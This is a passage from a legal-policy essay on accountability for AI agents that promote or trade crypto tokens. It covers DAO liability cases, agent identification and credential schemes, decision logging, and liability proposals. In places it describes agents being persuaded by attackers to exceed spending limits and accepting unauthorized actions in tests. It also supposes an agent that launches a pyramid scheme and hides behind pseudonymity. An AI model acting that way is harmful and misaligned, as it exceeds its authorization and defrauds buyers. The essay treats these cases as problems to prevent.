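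An entity gives buyers someone to sue, and it partly solves the problem with section 20(a). A foundation counts as a person under the Securities Exchange Act even though the agent doesn't. If the foundation is liable for a misleading post, whoever directs the foundation may be liable as its controlling person. Buyers would still have to show that the foundation had scienter, usually through what a director or employee knew.

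Setting up an entity doesn't cancel anyone's responsibility for what happened before it existed. Ayrey founded the Truth Collective partly to avoid a personal tax bill on the agent's assets, but any claim over the GOAT endorsement would still be against him. Courts can also reverse a transfer meant to keep assets away from people with claims on them. A person who commits fraud while running a company or foundation remains personally liable for it.

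### When nobody registers anything

Crypto projects often have no company or foundation behind them. Many call themselves decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, in which token holders vote on what the project does. Two federal judges in California have considered who is responsible when a DAO breaks the law.

The first case began with bZeroX, a company whose software let people make leveraged bets on crypto prices without the legally required registration. The company held "administrator keys" that let it change the code, suspend trading and direct users' funds. In August 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that the founders believed this would put the software beyond regulators' reach.

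The CFTC sued Ooki DAO, and several crypto groups filed briefs in the DAO's support. They argued that it was "a technology and not an entity", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In his *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), Judge William Orrick instead treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which the commodities statute counts as a person. Its token holders controlled the keys, and they controlled the software by voting. He imposed a $643,542 penalty for three violations and ordered the website's removal.

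The ruling is weak precedent because nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so the judge assumed the CFTC's factual claims were true. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explained that anyone who came to court would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

The CFTC defined the association as the token holders "who have voted those tokens", as Proskauer notes. The judgment was against the association and didn't order any individual voter to pay. In a separate order, the CFTC found the founders liable both as controlling persons of bZeroX and as members of the DAO, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Claims Precedent Setting Legal Victory in Ooki DAO Litigation* (2023). CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, objecting that liability for voting would discourage people from taking part in governance.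 Her objection is a good one, since holders can stay out of the association by never voting but join it even if they vote to obey the law.

The Lido DAO case could be more costly for participants. Lido pools users' ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels bought its token, LDO, on the Gemini exchange, lost money, and sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling an unregistered security (Midpage, 2024). Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that a DAO "seems designed, at least in part, to avoid legal liability" (excerpted in Midpage, 2024). In November 2024 he held that Samuels had adequately alleged that Lido was a general partnership.

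Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they don't intend to. Each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. Samuels alleged that Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly had helped govern Lido, and the judge let the claims against them proceed. The Defiant also lists Robot Ventures as a partner, but the judge dismissed the claim against that firm. According to Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, this was because Samuels hadn't alleged that Robot Ventures actively helped manage the DAO.

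Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that Samuels also didn't claim to have bought his tokens from any of the defendants. The judge allowed the case to continue because Lido had allegedly solicited purchases by the public. An unregistered group whose AI agent urges people to buy its token could face the same argument, if the token is a security. But the judge decided only that the allegations were sufficient, not that they were true.

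Both decisions depended on people having real power over the project. In 2024 a different federal court found that nobody controlled some of the programs used by Tornado Cash, a crypto-mixing service, because nobody could alter them. Most AI agents are more like Ooki's software, since somebody can change their instructions or turn off the server.

### A donor with no vote

The Lido case can be compared with Marc Andreessen's $50,000 grant to Truth Terminal because it involved Andreessen Horowitz, the firm he co-founded. The firm allegedly owned LDO tokens, helped to govern Lido and stood to share in its profits. The grant gave Andreessen no tokens, no vote and no share of anything the agent earned, so he was neither a voter, as the CFTC required of Ooki's members, nor a co-owner of a business, as a partnership requires. His connection was weaker even than that of Robot Ventures, which had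 invested for a return. He negotiated with the account in public about how it would spend the money, but this doesn't change his position, because people who give grants normally ask about plans.

The holders who later sent memecoins to the wallet had more to gain from the agent's posts, but they had no vote on the posts or the wallet. Their gifts may count as payment for promotion, which is a separate question from whether they ran the project.

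But a formal vote isn't always necessary. The CFTC, as quoted by the law firm Ifrah Law, called voting "an unambiguous way" of joining the Ooki association, which implies that there are other ways. A donor who received a share of the agent's trading profits and regularly told the operator which coins to buy would look very much like a partner, whatever they called the arrangement.

Some holders of the ai16z token could pitch investments to the fund's bot, which brought them closer to this than Truth Terminal's donors. Despite its name, the fund has no connection with Andreessen's firm. A pitch is weaker than a vote if the bot can ignore it, and owning the token alone probably wouldn't be enough under either decision. But a large holder whose pitches the bot usually followed would have real influence over what it bought.

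A foundation could also give its donors a vote, for example by letting them elect its council. They would then have more control than Andreessen had, but probably not much more personal risk, because a registered foundation is normally responsible for its own debts. Donors are most exposed to a claim like Samuels's when they help direct a profit-seeking agent that nobody has put into a legal entity.

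## Proposals to identify agents and their principals

At a forum on 28 October 2026, CFTC Chair Michael Selig said that current rules assume regulators can identify each market participant and its financial role. He said AI agents complicate this because they hold assets and trade for others. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that his example was a refrigerator that earns rewards on ether and puts them toward groceries. He used it to ask whether developers must register, who is responsible for an agent's actions, and how regulators could find the customer behind its trades.

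The role matters because the CFTC registers firms according to what they do. Firms that take customers' orders for derivatives, advise on trades or manage pooled money have different duties, and one agent could do all three. But these registration rules mostly concern derivatives. In ordinary crypto trading, the CFTC's main power is to pursue fraud and manipulation, so an operator whose agent buys memecoins from a liquidity pool might not have to register.

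Registering developers would also be difficult. The volunteers who contribute to an open-source framework such as ElizaOS usually don't know who runs it or what it trades. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Chair Details Plan to "Future Proof" Derivatives Markets* reports that Selig has told staff to issue guidance on whether developers of "non-custodial" software, which lets users control their own private keys, must register.

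The forum was the first in a series of public roundtables that the CFTC announced in September. Its agenda covered whether and how the rules apply when agents trade for people, but proposed no change, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Selig has indicated that new rules on AI in trading and advice are possible (*AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach at the forum and asked the industry for comments. No proposal specific to agents seems to have followed by early December.

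### Identifiers and the records attached to them

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares identifying AI systems to identifying aircraft. Investigators can use a plane's tail number to look up its maintenance history and past incidents. An AI system's ID would similarly be a unique string of characters (the identifier) linked to useful facts about the system (its attributes). For an agent that posts about crypto, the attributes might include its underlying model, earlier complaints about it and its operator's name.

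*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to selected outputs, such as requests to an outside service, so that investigators can link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the organization that runs the system for users). A service could refuse requests that lack an identifier. Agents can create other agents to split up a task, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that identifiers could help investigators link the subtasks back to the original task.

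An ID is only useful if outsiders can trust it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in the name of a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To prevent someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the issuer has to bind the ID to a particular output so that nobody can copy it onto another.

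The recipient must also trust whoever issued the ID. A company that runs a model for its customers could issue IDs for their agents and would have records to support them. Ayrey used his own modified version of Llama, so he would probably have issued Truth Terminal's ID himself. A signature would have shown that the ID came from him, but not that its contents were true.

The IDs that Chan and colleagues propose each belong to an "instance", which is roughly one chat session, and regenerating a response creates a new instance. If an operator generates ten versions of a post and publishes the last one, its ID identifies only the instance that produced that version. An investigator wouldn't learn about the nine rejected drafts unless somebody had linked the records. The scheme allows such links, and the paper suggests them for cases where one agent creates many others to run an influence campaign,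 but nothing would make an operator link drafts.

### Credentials for delegated authority

An exchange could use an identifier to learn which agent sent an order, but not whether anyone had authorized it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes that the user sign a credential for the agent. An outside service could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

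The credential contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, and information about the user. The user signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody later changes a spending limit from 10 SOL to 1,000, the check fails.

The service can also enforce the limits. In an example from South and colleagues, a user could put a credit card number and a budget in a flight-booking agent's instructions, but an attacker might persuade the agent to ignore the budget. If the booking service enforces the budget, the agent can't exceed it even if persuaded to try. An exchange could likewise enforce a limit on an agent's orders for an obscure token.

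An agent's credential may lead to a person with a verified identity, an employee's account or just an email address. If the email address is a throwaway, an investigator tracing a suspicious trade learns little from it.

South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols people use to let one app read their calendar in another. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, explains that these protocols fit agents poorly without changes because OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that permission passes directly to a single program. Developers often let an agent reuse its user's access token, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the user, or give it a permanent key with broad powers.

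Tracing an agent to its principal gets harder when agents hire other agents. Suppose an operator's agent pays a second agent to publicize a token, and the second pays a third to buy the token so that it looks popular. The exchange deals only with the third agent. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that would let every service in the chain trace the authority back to the operator. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes adding such chains to the existing OpenID Connect protocol. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, is still at an early stage.

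### A registry without names

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and its registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In the first registry, an operator lists an agent by creating an NFT that links to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. A second registry collects feedback from those who have dealt with the agent, and a third records the results of outside checks on its work.

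The registry helps strangers find agents and compare their histories, but it doesn't identify principals. Each entry belongs to a wallet address, and nobody has to supply a legal name. The owner can sell the entry along with its good reputation, and one person can use many addresses to leave favorable feedback. An agent that promotes tokens on Solana doesn't need to register.

Ordinary login protocols are by far the most widely used of these designs. Coinbase customers already delegate authority to an AI tool in a single step when they connect it to their account, and Coinbase knows who these customers are. ERC-8004 is available, but there seems to be no reliable count of the active agents that use it. The IDs of Chan and colleagues and the credentials of South and colleagues are still mainly proposals.

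### Why crypto makes agents harder to trace

Marino and Juels argue that crypto gives AI agents new ways to cause harm, partly because its users are pseudonymous. In their main example, an operator tells an agent to grow its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. Victims can see the scheme's address on the blockchain but may be unable to find the agent behind it, so nobody can stop it from launching another. They may not even know that an AI was involved.

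An agent, or the person behind it, can get around exchanges' identity checks by choosing a lax exchange or using a mixer, which combines many people's coins so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. Stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, also make it easier to spend crypto without cashing out.

Marino and Juels acknowledge that the public ledger sometimes reveals who people are and that some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. Their argument is strongest for an agent that does not seek attention. An agent that moves prices by posting needs a large public following, which makes its operator harder to hide. In the GOAT case, Truth Terminal's operator was publicly known, but nobody could name the token's creator or the early sellers, who may all have been human.

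### Following one trade

Suppose an operator verifies their identity at an exchange, buys SOL and sends it to an agent's wallet. The operator then signs a credential that lets the agent spend up to 25 SOL a day and sell what it buys. The agent may draft posts, but the operator must approve them.

A stranger messages the agent about a new coin, and the agent proposes spending 20 SOL on it. The operator's server logs the message, the model's version and instructions, and the proposal. A separate program compares the proposal with the credential and issues a one-time permission for that exact purchase. Ren and colleagues describe a test of this kind of design. An agent with direct access accepted all 36 unauthorized actions, and one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The version with a separate program accepted none and allowed all eight legitimate requests.

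The wallet signs the purchase, which appears on the blockchain and raises the price in the pool from the first section by 4%. The agent drafts five posts praising the coin, the operator approves the third, and followers spend 100 SOL. The agent then sells its tokens for about 24 SOL, a gain of 4 SOL before fees.

| Record | Who keeps it | What an investigator could learn | What would remain uncertain |
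|---|---|---|---|
| Signed credential | Operator, with a copy at any service that checks it | Which agent could act, and within what limits | Whether someone had stolen the operator's signing key |
| Decision log | Operator | What the agent had read and what it proposed | Whether the operator edited the log |
| Purchase and sale | Blockchain | The wallet, amounts and times | Whether a person or the agent started them |
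| Approval of the post | Operator, ideally with an outside copy | The exact text approved, and when | Whether the operator read it or knew about the purchase |
| Customer file | Exchange | Who sent SOL to the wallet | Who controls the wallet now |

Together, these records would show that the agent bought before the post and sold after it, and would link the agent to a named person, but they wouldn't show that this person planned the sale.

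A log entry reading "approved" is weak evidence of human approval, because the agent or anyone with access to the server could have written it. A signature made with a key the agent can't use would be better evidence. The signature should cover a digital fingerprint of the exact text, and an outside service should record the time. Marino and Juels suggest that platforms could ask for biometric evidence of human approval before unusual transactions, and the same check would work for posts. It would show that a person was there, but not that they had read what they approved.

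The approval should also cover the rejected drafts, which are missing for the GOAT endorsement. The approval screen could show how many of the tokens the agent and operator hold, and the signature could cover that figure too. The operator could then hardly claim not to have known about the holding. This would reduce the advantage US fraud rules give operators who never open the wallet.

None of this would prove that the model wrote the post. An operator could write an advertisement, approve it and publish it as the agent's own work. An investigator would need a record from whoever ran the model to detect this, and that record is less useful if the operator ran the model.

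### What trading agents don't yet log

Ren and colleagues examined what studies of trading agents record. They argue that to reconstruct a decision, a reviewer needs the agent's timestamped inputs, its stated reasoning, the intent behind the order, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. No study they reviewed recorded more than three of these five, and only a handful recorded human approvals and overrides. Trading firms may keep better records than researchers do, but a lone memecoin operator probably keeps worse ones.

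An agent's memory is a particular weakness because a claim stored there can influence its actions days or weeks later. In a hypothetical example from Ren and colleagues, an agent reads an altered headline on the first day and stores the belief that a company's outlook is good. It buys shares on the third day and again on the fifth. A log of the fifth day alone would make the purchase look reasonable. Similarly, a token's creator could praise the token in a private message weeks before an agent endorses it. An investigator would find the connection only if the log showed when the agent stored the claim and when it used it.

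Rerunning the model can't fully replace a missing log, because a model may decide differently when given the same inputs. In one set of tests, leading models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. But a rerun could still help with a question like the one about GOAT. If investigators had the exact model and everything it had read, they could ask it a thousand times whether it endorsed the coin. If 100 answers were favorable, they would know that about 10% of drafts were endorsements, give or take two percentage points. This requires a saved copy of the original model, because companies that host models often update them without notice.

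Existing record-keeping rules leave out much of the information about agents. US broker-dealers must store electronic records so that any alteration leaves a trace, but it is unsettled whether this covers an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but doesn't list algorithmic trading as high-risk. Six months would be too short anyway, since the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty.

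None of the supervisory texts that Ren and colleagues examined prescribes a format for agents' records. Algithami proposes a "Policy Decision Record" to document how an agent's rules were applied to each transaction. Such a record would be useful for purchases, but an agent can also move a price by posting something, without making a transaction, so the standard would also need to cover what agents publish.

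### Objections

People planning a fraud won't volunteer for a scheme that identifies them. Chan and colleagues answer that services could limit how quickly unidentified agents make financial transactions, without shutting them out. They note that secure web connections became normal without central enforcement, because browser developers, search engine companies and others pushed for them. This approach is less promising for memecoins, because anyone can trade with a token pool. Operators might even lose money by disclosing that a human is behind an agent, since GOAT's holders sold when they thought they had spotted one behind Truth Terminal.

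Voluntary records from well-meaning operators would still be useful. Ayrey volunteered several awkward facts, and an operator like him might keep an approval log if the software did it automatically. The log could also protect an honest operator against a false accusation.

Wallets and online identities are easy to replace, so an operator can abandon an agent with a bad record and start again the next day. Linking the record to a verified person would prevent this. A service could also accept a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human without revealing a name, and limit how many agents each holder may run. People would probably sell or rent out such credentials, as they already do with verified accounts. Requiring a deposit, which is discussed in the next section, would also make fresh starts expensive.

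Privacy is a more serious concern because the ledger is public and permanent. Anyone who learns which wallet belongs to an operator can see all of that wallet's transactions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users, or steal the IDs themselves. An operator like Ayrey, who was publicly linked to a wallet worth $43 million on paper, has good reason to worry about such attacks.

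Chan and colleagues suggest showing different information to different people. The public might see that an account belongs to an AI agent, while only the authorities could obtain the operator's name. This is a sensible compromise, but whoever stores the names could leak them or pass them on.

Finally, naming a principal doesn't establish who was at fault. The wallet's owner may have had nothing to do with the post, and the person who approved it may have believed it. In the Truth Terminal case, Ayrey's name was public from the start, but it was still unclear what he knew, when he received his tokens and how he chose the post. Approval and holding records would help answer those questions, so they would probably have been more useful in that case than an agent identifier.

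### Identification at exchanges and social platforms

A requirement to identify agents at the places they have to use would be harder to avoid than a voluntary scheme. Exchanges are the easiest place to start because many already verify their customers. They could also record whether a person or an agent placed each order, which agent it was, and who connected it. In November 2026 Selig said that platforms offering derivatives to US retail customers must register as exchanges or work through a licensed one, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Retail Derivatives Platforms Need Licenses or Partners* (2026). This would put more agents' trades through firms that verify their customers, but it doesn't cover ordinary memecoin purchases from a pool.

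For those purchases, an exchange could usually help identify the buyer only if the money passed through it before or after the trade. Investigators could ask who had funded a wallet that bought just before an endorsement, or who had cashed out just after one. This would not identify a trader who had used a mixer or an exchange in a country that ignored their requests.

An agent that only posts on social media may never deal with an exchange, but it needs an account on a platform. South and colleagues suggest that platforms could admit agents that act for verified people, instead of banning agents or leaving them unidentified. A platform could check the operator's identity privately, label the account as an agent's and keep a record of who approved each post. EU law already requires some companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that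 people may still not know which system it is.

Checking who runs every automated account would be intrusive, since many of these accounts post weather reports or jokes and some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous. A narrower rule could apply only to accounts that promote tokens held by the agent or its operator. It would add to the disclosure rules for paid promotion, which do little for buyers who can't find the promoter. An operator could evade the rule by posting as a human user, but the account would then lose the appeal of being an AI.

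These checks would not have identified GOAT's creator, who needed neither an exchange nor a verified social media account to launch a token. Launch sites could ask creators for identification, but people launched more than 2,000 tokens an hour on pump.fun during the period Gafarov studied, and most attracted almost no money. Checking only the creators of tokens that grow beyond a certain size would cost much less, but a creator could avoid the check by selling and leaving before the token reached that size.

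## Proposals to assign liability

To get their money back, buyers need to know who runs an agent, and they need a rule that makes someone pay. The proposals differ in whom they hold liable and what a buyer must prove, which affects how much reason operators and developers have to be careful.

### What AB 316 changes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect in January 2026. If a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed them, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to others.

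Air Canada once made an argument close to the one AB 316 bars. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could book a full-fare flight to a funeral and claim a discount afterward. The airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, cites the case and notes that no defendant is known to have won with such a defense.

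California's AB 316 doesn't create liability. The Senate committee's staff point out that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would impose strict liability, meaning responsibility without proof of intent or carelessness. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) says in response that the bill leaves the basis for liability unchanged.

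If an agent endorsed a coin today as Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT, and a buyer in California sued the operator for negligence, the operator couldn't use the defense that the agent had acted on its own. The operator could still argue that the buyer would have bought the coin anyway, or that traders who pestered the agent were to blame.

The buyer's more basic problem is that negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's highest court ruled that businesses near a large gas leak couldn't recover lost income from the gas company in negligence, since the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Someone who lost money on a coin is in a similar position. A fraud claim avoids that rule but requires a guilty state of mind, and AB 316 doesn't stop an operator from arguing that they believed the post. As a state law, AB 316 also can't remove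 a defense to a federal claim under Rule 10b-5.

The Assembly committee's staff expect AB 316 to matter most when nobody can trace an AI's behavior to a human design choice. The law bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but it still lets them dispute foreseeability. An operator may therefore be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, and courts will have to decide how much that differs from the barred defense.

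### Charging whoever deploys the agent

In 2023 Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) bill, which expired without becoming law. As Choudhuri describes it, the bill would have made anyone who deployed AI strictly liable for what it did, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Care is normally no defense under strict liability, so the bill was closer to a negligence rule with the burden of proof reversed, requiring deployers to show that they had been careful.

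This would make a large difference to a firm trading on a real market with a program like Byrd's, which nobody had told to mislead anyone. Buyers wouldn't have to prove a guilty state of mind, and the firm would have to explain its precautions. One obvious precaution would be to run the program with and without its posts, as Byrd did, and find out why the posts were profitable.

Choudhuri objects to blanket liability for users and developers. She argues that AI agents often go beyond their programmed limits and that charging people who couldn't have foreseen this may discourage useful products. Her objection is weaker against the FAIRR bill, which would have protected an operator who took reasonable steps. A bigger difficulty is that there is no accepted standard for what an operator should do before letting an agent praise memecoins.

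She proposes instead a sliding scale, on which the standard of liability would depend on the AI's purpose, design and degree of autonomy, how predictable its harms were, how closely people supervised it, and how well they could follow its decisions. At one end, companies and underwriters would be strictly liable if they used autonomous AI without meaningful safeguards to prepare the documents for an initial public offering. At the other, a company that used closely supervised AI to help draft routine disclosures from verified historical data would be liable only if someone proved scienter.

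Most agents with wallets fall between these examples. An unattended agent that praises whatever it holds would be closer to the strict end, and Truth Terminal, whose operator chose among drafts, would be closer to the lenient end. The scale would correct a perverse feature of the US fraud rules, which make it easier to sue an operator who checks the agent's wallet than one who never looks. Under Choudhuri's approach, an operator who really supervised the agent would face a more lenient standard.

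But supervision is easy to fake. An operator who approves every draft unread would still claim the lenient standard, and a court would need good approval records to distinguish that operator from one who reviews the drafts. Operators also couldn't know which standard applied to them until a judge had weighed all the factors.

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), law professors at Yale, propose a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They worry that rules based on intent could shield the use of AI from liability. They note that when intentions are hidden or missing, the law already sometimes treats people as if they intended the results of their acts, and sometimes asks instead whether they behaved reasonably.

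Under one proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people who design, maintain and use the program would have to act reasonably, even where the law now holds a human liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

They argue that high standards of proof exist partly to protect human freedom. If people could be punished for honest mistakes in what they say, many would stay silent. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

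The presumption that an agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions works badly for market manipulation. In a small token pool, any favorable post from a popular agent will foreseeably attract buyers and raise the price. If the agent is presumed to intend that result, an honest joke about a coin looks like an attempt to move the market. A court would still have to require deception, such as a false claim or a hidden stake.

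The reasonableness standard is more promising. Ayres and Balkin apply it to defamation, where a language model generates false claims that a real person committed crimes. Someone who publishes the model's output has their own intentions, so the ordinary defamation rules apply. A reasonable person knows that models produce false claims and should take reasonable steps to verify a claim before spreading it.

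Applied to markets, that duty would cover an operator who believes and publishes an agent's false report that a large exchange will list a coin. Under current law, the operator lacks scienter, and the outsider who planted the rumor may be out of reach. A duty to verify would make the operator liable for not checking with the exchange. It would not cover the GOAT endorsement, because "a funny meme" is an opinion, which cannot be verified.

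Ayres and Balkin would also require companies that train a model, adapt it or host it for others to reduce foreseeable risks, with duties that depend on their role. For example, a launchpad that lets anyone create an agent with its own token might have to include warnings or limits on promotion, even if it never saw a particular post.

### What Congress could change

Courts and the SEC can't adopt this standard for Rule 10b-5 unless Congress amends the statute, because the Supreme Court based the scienter requirement on the words of section 10(b). A different provision lets the SEC pursue some careless misstatements in the sale of securities, but private buyers generally can't sue under it.

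Joseph Hall calls on Congress to act in the first of five articles on AI agents and securities law. According to Davis Polk, the series covers the strain on disclosure rules, the categories of regulated firm, and the law on scienter and manipulation. Hall draws his lessons from the regulation of crypto, but Congress has been slow to act there and has still not passed the CLARITY Act.

On 23 June 2026 eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC Chair Paul Atkins to ask whether new law is necessary now that retail brokerages let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports that they asked about investor protection, brokers' duties and developers' accountability, and requested an answer by 31 July. They pointed out that platforms tell customers the platform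 may not control, supervise or audit these agents. Such a warning may affect a dispute between a brokerage and its customer, but it can't determine what either of them owes to other traders.

Other proposals focus on developers. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The sponsors' announcement also promises civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Penalties can deter a company, but they normally go to the government, not to the people who lost money.

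Letting regulators block dangerous models would do little to protect people who buy a promoted coin, because an operator can promote one with a model that no regulator would consider dangerous. Ayrey built Truth Terminal on a model that anyone could download.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE bill, as described by VentureBeat, would protect developers from lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the AI would keep their ordinary duties. The lone operator of a memecoin agent is hardly a professional in that sense, so a buyer might have no developer to sue and no clear standard for judging the operator.

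The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state law that would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Companies and individuals who only deploy the models would be exempt. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

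That rule may be sensible for a disaster that only the developer could have prevented. It suits a pump and dump poorly, because these schemes are rarely catastrophic and the operator is usually best placed to prevent them. If a similar rule covered smaller losses, Meta could have owed money for GOAT because Ayrey had modified one of its models, while Ayrey would have been exempt.

### Product liability and purely financial losses

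Product liability is the traditional way to hold a manufacturer responsible without proving intent. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would treat the developer of an advanced model as its manufacturer, unless somebody else had substantially and unforeseeably altered it. To judge whether a model was defective, courts would consider how controllable and secure it was and how it was tested before release. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and whoever paid would have to recover the others' shares.

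The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, also concerns defective designs. Under the text on congress.wiki, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. A claimant might point to an alternative like Ayrey's filter, which reduced Truth Terminal's dealings with crypto. But the bill is aimed at developers, and a general-purpose model that will praise a coin on request isn't obviously defective.

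The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. It excludes purely financial loss, which its introductory text lists as an example of damage that doesn't trigger liability by itself.

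A person who bought a coin because a defective agent praised it would have no claim under the directive, which excludes purely financial losses. Someone whose wallet software deleted the only copy of a private key might have one, because they lost data. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* warns that most claimants would struggle to prove causation even for harms the directive covers. US product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses too, so calling an agent a defective product would help few buyers unless legislators also changed what counts as harm.

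| Rule | Who would pay | What a buyer would have to show | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Anyone liable under another rule | Everything the other rule requires | Defendants stop blaming the agent |
| FAIRR bill | Whoever deployed the AI | Harmful conduct by the AI, after which the deployer must show precautions | Operators test agents and keep records |
| Sliding scale | The firm or person using the AI | More fault where people supervised closely | Operators supervise, or pretend to |
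| Ayres and Balkin's standard | Designers, hosts and operators | Unreasonable conduct and foreseeable harm | Operators check claims before publishing |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | Developers of advanced models | That the model caused catastrophic harm | Developers restrict their models |
| EU product liability | Manufacturers | A defect, and injury or damage to property or data | None for trading losses |

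### Sponsors, insurance and deposits

A clear liability rule does not help buyers if the defendant has no money. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) considers three ways to pay for the harm an agent does.

Under sponsor liability, the person who created or operates the agent pays for all the harm it causes. This is the simplest arrangement and the closest to existing law. It also addresses a concern in *SoK* that when responsibility is spread over the model's provider, the framework's developers and the deployer, none of them has enough reason to invest in security. Similarly, Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents keeps organizations legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow its voluntary guidance, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026).

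Xu objects that sponsors would tightly control their agents to limit their own liability, which would prevent real autonomy. For people who buy what an agent recommends, tight control seems more like a benefit. The objection makes sense only if independence is valuable in itself, as it is in Xu's vision of agents as economic peers of humans.

Under compulsory insurance, every agent would need a policy, priced according to the agent's record, reputation and safety certificates. The insurer would pay victims and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under a staked deposit, somebody would lock up crypto in advance as security for any damage, with a larger deposit required for an agent with a worse record. Xu recommends starting with sponsor liability and moving gradually toward insurance and deposits.

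### A loss of $10 million

Suppose an agent publishes a false claim about a coin, buyers lose $10 million, and a court holds the operator liable. The agent has a deposit of $500,000, and the operator owns another $1 million. If the buyers collect all of it, they recover $1.5 million, or 15% of their losses. Someone who lost $1,000 gets $150 before legal fees. A debt for fraud usually survives bankruptcy, so the buyers might also collect something from the operator's later earnings, but probably not the remaining $8.5 million.

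The limit on what the operator can lose also weakens its incentive to be careful. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 2% a year, and better controls costing $60,000 a year would halve it. The controls would prevent an average of $100,000 in losses a year (1% of $10 million), so they are worth buying. But because the operator can lose at most $1.5 million, they would save it an average of only $15,000 a year, or $10,000 if donors had supplied the deposit, and a selfish operator would skip them.

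Insurance for the full $10 million could fix this. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a policy would cost $200,000 a year without the controls and $100,000 with them, so the operator would save $100,000 in premiums by spending $60,000 on the controls. After a disaster, the buyers would recover everything, and the insurer could get back at most $1.5 million from the deposit and the operator.

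Compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can check that an agent's controls exist and still work. The insurer also needs a record of past losses to set the price, and hardly any exists for agents that promote tokens. Insurers might refuse to cover memecoins, and compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban. Alqithami lists blockchain-based insurance, with terms tied to evidence of an agent's safety, as a direction for research.

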